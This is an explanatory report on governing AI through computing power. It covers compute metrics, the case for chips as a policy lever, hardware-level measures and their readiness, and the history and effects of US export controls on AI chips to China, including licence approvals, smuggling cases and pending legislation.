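# Governing AI through computing power: which policies are ready and what they risk

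## What computing power is and why governments use it to govern AI

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of processors to carry out arithmetic. Building and running current AI systems takes enormous amounts of it, supplied by specialised chips that very few companies know how to make. Governments use this dependence as a policy tool, an approach commonly called compute governance. The United States restricts who may buy the most advanced chips, the European Union attaches legal duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of arithmetic, and several countries pay for public machines that researchers can use. Other measures exist only as designs, such as chips that stop working when a licence runs out.

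Much of the field's vocabulary comes from one long paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argued that governments can find, count and withhold chips more easily than anything else that goes into AI. Its nineteen authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Five listed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, among their affiliations. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the nineteen (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), concedes that readers may suspect a bias towards AI developers and calls the suspicion healthy.

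### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with an input. To process a sentence, a computer turns it into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights, adds up the results and repeats the procedure through many layers. Each step is simple, but there are a great many of them. Most steps do not have to wait for one another, so an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at the same time. The first chips used this way were graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had designed to draw images and which researchers adopted for neural networks around 2010 to 2012.

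Policy papers often refer to the H100, a data-centre GPU made by the American company Nvidia. According to Nvidia's datasheet, the faster of its two versions holds 80 gigabytes of memory, draws up to 700 watts and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes a second. Connection speed matters as much as calculation speed because training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to each other. Developers therefore wire them into clusters inside a single data centre.

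Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds vast amounts of text or images through the network, repeatedly measuring how far its output is from the correct one and adjusting the weights slightly. Further training on smaller, better-chosen datasets or on human feedback makes the model more useful and usually takes much less computing power. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce an answer or an action.

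Training a model takes far more compute than producing one answer, but a popular model produces billions of answers, so running models, known as inference, can use more compute in total than training them. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload, and Google estimated that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021. Both estimates predate ChatGPT. For a regulator, how the compute is distributed matters more than each activity's share of the total. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, is a single enormous job, while running one copy of it may take only a few dozen chips, which could be anywhere.

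Sastry and colleagues use this difference to explain why rules on the use of AI would not be enough. Someone can leak or steal a model's weights and run them where regulators can't see. A single use can also do disproportionate harm. For example, once a model has helped to design a pathogen, the design can circulate without the model. They conclude that governments need some control over training, at least for the worst risks. The distinction between training and use is less firm than it was in 2024. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of the engineering behind such proposals, Ansari (2026) points out that developers now gain capability by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and that hardly anyone has worked out how to govern compute used that way.

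### Three ways to measure compute

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP gives the size of a job, whichever chips did it and however long they took. Outside researchers put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a two followed by twenty-five zeros. Laws that single out large models count in this unit. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, is the speed of a machine.)

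Total processing performance, or TPP, rates a chip. It is the US export rules' measure: the number of operations the chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the faster H100, the datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A footnote adds that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the multiplications because the model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, and that the speed without it is half as high. The calculation uses the lower figure:

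3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

TPP multiplies by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. On 16-bit numbers, the same H100 performs only 989.5 trillion operations a second, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832. A manufacturer therefore cannot change this chip's rating by quoting a different number format. The slower H100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, is rated 12,104, so chips with the same product name can have different ratings. TPP also leaves out memory and connection speed, which both affect how useful a chip is for AI.

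Chip-hours measure chip use, with one chip-hour equal to one chip running for one hour. Cloud companies, which rent out chips in their data centres, bill in this unit, so they already keep the records. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires an assumption about how much of their peak speed the chips achieved, because chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 achieves 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, which gives roughly 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. A training run the size of GPT-4's would then need about 19 million chip-hours. At their assumed price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $105 million, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish it in 39 days.

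A run of 10^26 FLOP is five times as large. It would take about 94 million chip-hours, cost more than $500 million and last over six months on the same cluster. The paper's figure for this much compute, "no less than $100 million", is true but far too low because it is based on the figure for GPT-4. The estimate depends as much on how fully the chips are used as on their price. If they reached 40% of their peak performance instead of 30%, the same money would buy a third more training. A cloud company knows exactly how many chip-hours its customers use but can only estimate their FLOP.

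### Why chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or people

The case for governing compute begins with how much of it AI developers now use. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 350 million, doubling roughly every six months. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for a factor of about 40 to 90 over the thirteen years. Nearly all the rest came from spending more, chiefly on ever larger clusters. Scaling laws gave developers a reason to spend more. These are regularities, measured across many models, which show that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. They are less reliable for predicting when a particular skill will appear.

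That makes compute important, but not necessarily governable. To argue that it is also governable, Sastry and colleagues name four properties and use their own judgement to grade the other ingredients of AI and the finished model on each.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
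| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because the hardware takes up a lot of space and uses a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a size that Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. The building needs permits, a grid connection and cooling equipment, and it is visible in satellite images. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Datasets and algorithms are harder to detect because they fit on a disk. Researchers are somewhat easier to notice than either, since they publish and change jobs in public.

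Detection has some serious limits. Satellite images show buildings but not the work inside them, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers. An operator might also build underground. Developers may even stop needing a single large building. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines scattered across continents, using ordinary internet connections. He also cites Mueller, a sceptic, who holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling the whole computing infrastructure. That objection is hard to answer for small models, but for frontier models it depends on whether scattered training can keep up with the largest clusters. Ansari calls this unclear, but thinks that if it can, detectability could erode within a decade.

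Computing power is excludable, which means that its holder can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to use an AI chip must own or rent it, and whoever physically holds the chip can unplug it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict, because copying them costs almost nothing and withdrawing the original does not recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A state can influence the supply of skilled people by granting or refusing visas and paying for degrees, but civil liberties rightly stop it from going much further.

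Regulators can measure compute mostly by counting chips and reading their specifications. They could also count the words in a dataset, but the count wouldn't measure how useful the data is for training a model. Talent is even harder to measure, because citation counts favour older researchers and vary by discipline, and there is no unit of ability that an agency could use to set a threshold.

The fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, does the most to make the others usable. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. In 2020, TSMC of Taiwan held about 90% of the market for contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips (those labelled 10 nanometres and below), and Samsung of South Korea held the rest. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Three American cloud companies, Amazon,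 Microsoft and Google, owned most of the data centres outside China that could train a large model. Data and skilled people come from a much wider range of places.

These shares date from about 2020 to 2023, so they don't describe the market in 2026. Their definitions also slightly overstate the leaders' dominance. A count of GPUs leaves out Google's TPU, an AI chip that is not a GPU, and a count of contract manufacturing leaves out factories that make chips for their own parent company. ASML's position probably changes most slowly, because its machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Ansari notes that assessments of China's progress in building its own supply chain differ widely. A narrow supply chain gives leverage to the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the handful of other places where the few companies are located, but very little to a government that only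 buys chips.

None of the four properties shows that compute is a good measure of danger. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outdid human experts after training with less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A regulator could not tell a harmful model of similar size from a harmless one by its compute. Researchers also removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, with one GPU and $200. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability each year. Sastry and colleagues accept all this and limit their claim to risks from a small number of very compute-intensive general models.

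### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

In the paper's scheme, governments can use compute in three ways. The first is to gain visibility, which means learning who is training and running advanced AI, where and on what scale. Public information already gives a rough picture, because only a few organisations can afford the machines. A government can learn more by requiring developers to report large training runs, keeping a register of chips and their owners, or asking cloud companies to find out who is renting. These customer checks are the plainest case of visibility, but they also show its limits. A government can tell little about what a customer was computing from a name and a number of chip-hours.

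Allocation means changing who gets compute, either by supplying it or by withholding it. Governments can supply it by funding it publicly. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) mentions the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American pilot scheme, as a way to support research on climate, health or defence against the misuse of AI. Export controls withhold compute from a rival. More drastically, a government could set the pace of the whole field by capping the number of AI chips that factories produce in a year, or by buying most of the output and releasing it gradually, much as states do with petroleum reserves. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a cap would raise prices, which would most hurt those who can barely afford compute now, and would discourage investment in new factories. They add that a reserve would tie up large sums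 in chips that lose value in storage, and would give the officials in charge a power over technical progress that societies rarely grant to anyone.

Enforcement is how a government responds when someone breaks the rules. It can fine a company or cut off its supply of chips, and a cloud company can refuse a customer who has not handed in a required safety audit. A more novel idea is to build the rules into the hardware, for example with chips that limit or license their own use. A government could then restrict particular uses instead of refusing chips to an entire country. The paper itself describes these measures as "highly speculative".

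The three uses overlap. Withholding chips from a company that has broken a rule is both allocation and enforcement, and neither works well without the visibility to find the company.

### How close a measure is to working

Policy papers tend to describe measures that already exist, such as a reporting form, in the same tone as those that don't, such as a tamper-proof chip. To separate them, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, collected 20 hardware-level measures from the literature and graded each on a four-point scale. He adapted the scale from technology readiness levels (TRL), the nine steps engineers use to describe how far a technology has come from idea to routine operation.

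| Grade | TRL | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Export controls on chips |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | Customer checks by cloud companies |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-proof counters of operations on the chip |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept without a clear path to building it | Training that starts only when several parties sign for it |

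The work is an April 2026 preprint by a single author. He based the grades on his own reading of published papers, with no expert panel to check them, and he acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. The grades are adequate for a first sorting, but not for settling a close call between neighbouring grades.

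Several measures receive more than one grade, and attestation shows why. An attestation is a statement that a chip signs with a secret key to prove which chip it is or what it is running. The manufacturer burns the key into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. On request, it then reports its identity and software and signs the report with the key. An outsider can verify the signature without learning the key. The H100 already has this function because companies that rent chips want assurance that neither the machine's owner nor its other users can read their data.

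Ansari therefore grades attestation as "near-term" where it builds on these commercial products, but as "requires R&D" where it must withstand a hostile state that has the chip in its own laboratory. The products he reviewed also could not attest to jobs spread over many GPUs, which include every large training run.

A high grade can still mislead, because a measure needs a law that permits or compels it as well as the technology. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which obliged American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. After a new order revoked it in January 2025, developers could still count their operations but no longer had to report them to the government.

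A measure can be technically ready before it is legally or administratively ready, and for many measures legal or administrative readiness is harder to achieve. Inspecting a data centre requires no new technology, and Ansari grades it as currently deployable, but every visit takes trained staff, and nobody is watching between visits. His grade for customer checks points to the same problem. Any one cloud company can easily ask for a customer's identity, but a customer can split a job among several companies, which would have to share information to notice. He grades the technology for remotely disabling chips as requiring R&D and its political acceptance as speculative, since few states would run their economies on chips that another state can switch off.

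### Privacy, economic cost and concentration of power

Every measure also has drawbacks for someone. Sastry and colleagues discuss these drawbacks at length and propose safeguards, mainly to keep the controls from applying to small users. Three risks recur across the cases.

Monitoring computing power can expose private information and trade secrets. A record of what someone computes can reveal their health, politics or friendships. The danger to individuals is smaller at the scale of a frontier training run, because no private person spends $100 million renting chips, and the secrets at stake belong mostly to companies. A competitor who learns how much compute went into a model can estimate what it would cost to match it, and a saboteur can use the location and layout of a data centre. A regulator that gathers such facts from every leading developer becomes a prime target for espionage,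 and officials who leave for jobs in industry take some of the knowledge with them. Collecting less information reduces these risks but also limits what the regulator can verify.

Economic cost includes compliance and enforcement expenses, lost sales for chip makers, higher prices for buyers, and useful work that never gets done. The last of these is the largest unknown. US government statisticians estimate that the digital economy makes up about 10% of the country's output, and critics of regulation attribute much of its growth to people being free to compute without permission. A rule that initially covers only a few very large companies may cover much of the industry as the use of compute grows. Some costs appear later, since a country that cannot buy chips has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain, and the sellers may then lose both the market and their leverage.

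Concentration of power means that a few companies, one government or one group of states gain control over AI. Large companies may shape the rules so that only they can comply. A government that decides who gets compute can favour its supporters and deny compute to its critics. Anyone who controls a switch that disables chips remotely, including a hacker, can use it as a weapon. States that make chips also gain power over states that import them.

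It is not obvious whether governing computing power would increase or reduce this last risk. Sastry and colleagues describe control over computing as fairly widely distributed, but they also show that only one, two or three companies operate at each critical step of the supply chain, so private companies already hold a great deal of power. Public computers for universities could reduce that power slightly. Giving several parties a veto over dangerous training runs would prevent any one of them from acting alone, but it would also let each of them block all the others.

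## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a government licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, decides which chips need a licence, for which destinations, and how strictly to judge applications. It has changed all three repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces the wider effort back to 2018 and says it aims to preserve the American lead in advanced chips and in the AI that runs on them. The US government also wants to keep the chips from helping the Chinese military.

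The controls are the longest trial so far of whether withholding compute from a rival works.

### Which chips need a licence

Whether a data-centre chip falls under the controls depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is the TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a manufacturer could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and a buyer could wire them together.

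BIS set the current thresholds in October 2023. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower band covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could often ship these chips after notifying BIS and waiting for its reply.

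The controls depend on the destination as well as the chip. BIS places countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, in Country Group D:5. It normally reviews applications to sell to these countries or Macau under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. The same presumption applies to sales to a company whose headquarters or parent is in one of those places, even if its data centre is elsewhere. BIS also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of organisations that need a licence for a much wider range of American goods.

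TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a chip made abroad as an American item if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory that depends on American equipment. The supply chain is so concentrated that practically every factory for advanced chips depends on this equipment. BIS can therefore require a licence when a chip moves from Taiwan to China, or later from one foreign country to another.

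### From the first rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both the equivalent of at least 4,800 TPP and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon got around the rule by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second and the arithmetic speed almost unchanged. It could legally sell them both for about a year. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test, added a test of performance density and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 further countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024, it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

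The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, went much further and covered the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo remained shut out. Everyone else received a national quota, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that passed a security review. The basic quota was 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027, which is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s:

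790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 49,899

American cloud companies could build more than that in a middle-tier country, but they had to keep most of their AI chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with the most compute. Supporters hoped it would stop smuggling through third countries and keep the largest clusters under US and allied control. Critics, including Nvidia, expected middle-tier countries to turn to Chinese suppliers.

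Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it. One reason it gave was that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-class status. The quotas never took effect, so there is no evidence of whether they would have worked.

### The H20 and the H200 against the thresholds

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 limits. It does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the lower band begins. Its processor measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in that band despite its TPP.

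The export control thresholds measured what mattered most for training. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Running a large model requires the chip to read the weights from memory repeatedly, so the H20 is much better at inference than its TPP suggests.

Over the following months, the government changed its mind about the H20 twice. In April 2025, it told Nvidia by letter that the chip needed a licence because of its memory and connection speed, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July, officials promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and were discouraging companies from buying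 it, so Nvidia sold few.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20 and more than three times the licensing threshold. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The old thresholds still determine whether a chip needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip is below two new ceilings.

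| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Compared with the threshold of 4,800 TPP | Compared with the 2026 ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Half | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 3.3 times | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | 4.4 times | Just below both |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 7.5 times | Above both |

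The ceilings are just high enough to include the MI325X, a competitor to the H200 made by the American company AMD. They exclude Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which are a generation newer than the H200.

An exporter must meet several conditions before BIS will consider an application on these terms. It must certify that American customers will not wait longer for the same product and that the order will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must check its own cloud customers, and the application must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Laboratory tests can measure a chip's speed, but BIS relies largely on the exporter and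 the buyer to declare who will use it.

The revision covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chips from Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States first, where the laboratory can access them and the government can collect its fee as an import duty. A Chinese company can apply on easier terms to install H200s in China than in its own data centre in Malaysia, where it still faces a presumption of denial.

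Chinese companies may have helped write the conditions they are subject to. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, sent Teter a draft in early 2026. Teter passed it to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, collected their edits and presented their position on a call between US agencies. This is the Republican majority's summary of a closed interview, and its headings are worded more strongly than the testimony beneath them.

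### What BIS approved and what arrived

The public seldom learns which export licences BIS grants. On 19 November 2026, the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, published the records for AI chips, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the controls. Companies had requested licences for 3.4 million chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that 879,868 were approved between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the number requested.

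Four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies account for 31% of the approved chips: Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risk. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

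If one developer had all the approved chips in a single cluster, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than five days. Such a run takes about 94 million H100-hours, and an H200 calculates as fast as an H100. But the licences were spread across many competing companies, and most of the chips never arrived.

The published records list the approved orders as "not shipped". Outlook India, citing Reuters, reported that by May 2026 about ten companies had clearance but none had received an H200. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. No public source gives the number delivered, but it must be a small fraction of 879,868. The approvals are evidence of what the US government was willing to allow, but little evidence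 of how much compute China gained.

### Smuggling and prosecutions

Illegal sales are harder to count. In the most cited estimate, Grunewald and Fist (2025) put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Their report for the Center for a New American Security, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives such a wide range because they relied on press reports, dealers' claims and their own judgement of how much smuggling stays hidden. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. Both figures are estimates, but they make it unlikely that smuggling is trivial.

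Court cases give firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. Smugglers have mostly used intermediaries in third countries and false statements about the final buyer. In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two people over chips worth tens of millions of dollars. In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in a case involving about 400 A100s that had already left the country. In December, on the same day as Trump's decision to allow H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

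The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with an American server maker. They allege that the defendants helped sell about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia and that many of them went on to China. The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought, including servers that may never have reached China.

The US government also suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its own checks had found no diversion. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter ordered Nvidia in October 2025 to block sales to Megaspeed, but Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast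 Asia about a later block on related companies. He also testified that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Even if there was no wrongdoing, the case shows that a manufacturer may know little about its chips after selling them.

### China's own chips and the compute gap

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated about 805,000. Much of the gap depends on stockpiles, because Huawei had obtained many processors made by TSMC and had bought high-bandwidth memory before the controls covered it. Those stocks will run out, so output in 2025 is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can sustain without foreign parts. Even on the high estimate, BIS approved more chips for export to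 China in six months than Huawei made in a year.

A count of chips also leaves out how powerful each one is. Feith (2026), a former US official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. McGuire combined power and quantity in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He estimated that Huawei's total AI chip production would supply 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

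Both men favour strict controls, and both rely on companies' published plans for chips that did not yet exist. Comparing single chips also somewhat overstates Nvidia's lead, since Huawei makes up for weaker processors by linking 384 of them into one system. That system outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system from the same period but needs about four times as much electricity, which China can supply more easily than it can make the chips.

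*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates the gap by listing individual computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power on the list and China had 15%. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators have good reason not to disclose their machines, so China's true share could be higher. All these methods indicate a large American lead, but none measures its size well.

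### Whether the controls slow China down

Two Republican committee chairmen, Mast and Rick Crawford, said after a classified briefing in April 2026 that the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind their statement. Evidence from Chinese companies is more persuasive. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Korea Times reported that in November 2026 Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened the rules. They would be unlikely to do this if they could get enough good chips at home.

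DeepSeek is also the example most often cited by people who think the controls fail. In December 2024, it published V3, a model close to the best American ones of the time, and reported training it for 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At the rate assumed for the H100, 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, the training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 shows that better algorithms can make up for a lot of missing hardware. But DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had sold legally under the flawed first rule, so V3 is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer could do under the later rules.

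Opponents of the controls argue that they help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long said that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. On this view, if they cannot, Huawei gains their customers, their revenue and the programmers who would otherwise have written software for Nvidia's chips. Kessler made a similar argument when BIS announced the H200 decision, which he expected to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration adds that the chips on offer are generations behind the latest.

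For now, Chinese chipmakers seem to be limited more by production capacity than by demand. ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and Chinese factories also struggle to produce enough high-bandwidth memory. If so, Huawei already sells every chip it can make, and each imported H200 adds to China's total computing power. If Huawei instead lacked customers, every H200 that Washington blocked would become a Huawei sale, and the controls would help fund the company's development.

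The argument that export controls speed up China's chip industry is stronger over ten years, because a protected home market gives investors confidence to fund new factories. But Beijing began its national chip fund in 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, long before the controls, and its regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 chip when Washington allowed them. China would probably have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, though perhaps less urgently and with customers less willing to buy domestic chips. There is fairly good evidence that the controls have reduced the number of advanced chips in China, but much weaker evidence on how far this has set back Chinese AI.

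### What the controls cost

Nvidia's revenue from China was $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, about 13% of its total. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, compared with more than a third in 2024. The Dutch government, which controls ASML's exports, tightened its restrictions under heavy American pressure, so American policy also costs ASML revenue.

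Third countries are less certain of how many chips they can buy than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which set quotas. Since the rule's withdrawal, large purchases have depended on negotiation with the US government. In November 2025, the government approved chips worth about $1 billion for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Democrats in Congress objected in a letter published by the office of Rep. Meeks, citing both countries' human rights records and ties with China. The arrangement gives a few American officials considerable power over which countries can build advanced AI.

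The controls intrude little on individuals because the licence applications concern companies. But the government collects commercial secrets, such as order sizes and lists of remote users, and Mast's release shows that Congress can publish at least some of this information.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act

Congress has responded to the H200 decision with two bills that would reduce the administration's discretion. Mast introduced one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, in December 2025. In its original form, the bill treated AI chips somewhat like weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the administration would have to notify Congress before allowing sales to China and other adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, and Congress would have 30 days to act. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House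 Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, despite White House opposition. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) adds that the bill would write important security requirements from the H200 rule into law.

The bill has since become stricter in one respect. According to Eastland, it is now meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against renting such chips in overseas data centres to Chinese AI companies, a practice that a BIS rule of November 2026 has begun to restrict. The White House supplied provisions on these rentals but did not endorse the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

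The Match Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, concerns the machines that make chips. American, Japanese and Dutch rules differ, so a toolmaker in one country can often supply a Chinese factory that its competitors in another are barred from supplying. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* reports a House inquiry's finding that Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. American toolmakers made some of these sales, so differences between national rules do not account for the whole sum.

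Under the bill, US officials would first negotiate with allied governments. If the allies did not tighten their rules, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction over all their chipmaking tools that contain American technology, according to the advocacy group FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). Earlier versions would have banned ASML and others from maintaining restricted machines already in China. The latest version requires them to ask for US permission. Because the machines need regular servicing, control over maintenance gives the US control over existing factories as well as new ones. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast argues that China cannot make its own advanced chips without such machines and probably will not be able to for years. If he is right, the bill would limit Chinese chip production more than any rule on finished chips. But it would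 also cause a dispute with the allies whose cooperation the controls need.

Both bills may soon become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), and the Senate's version already contained both measures. On 4 December, Eastland reported that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed had agreed to include them in the final text, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track chips. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

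### A measure in force but hard to enforce

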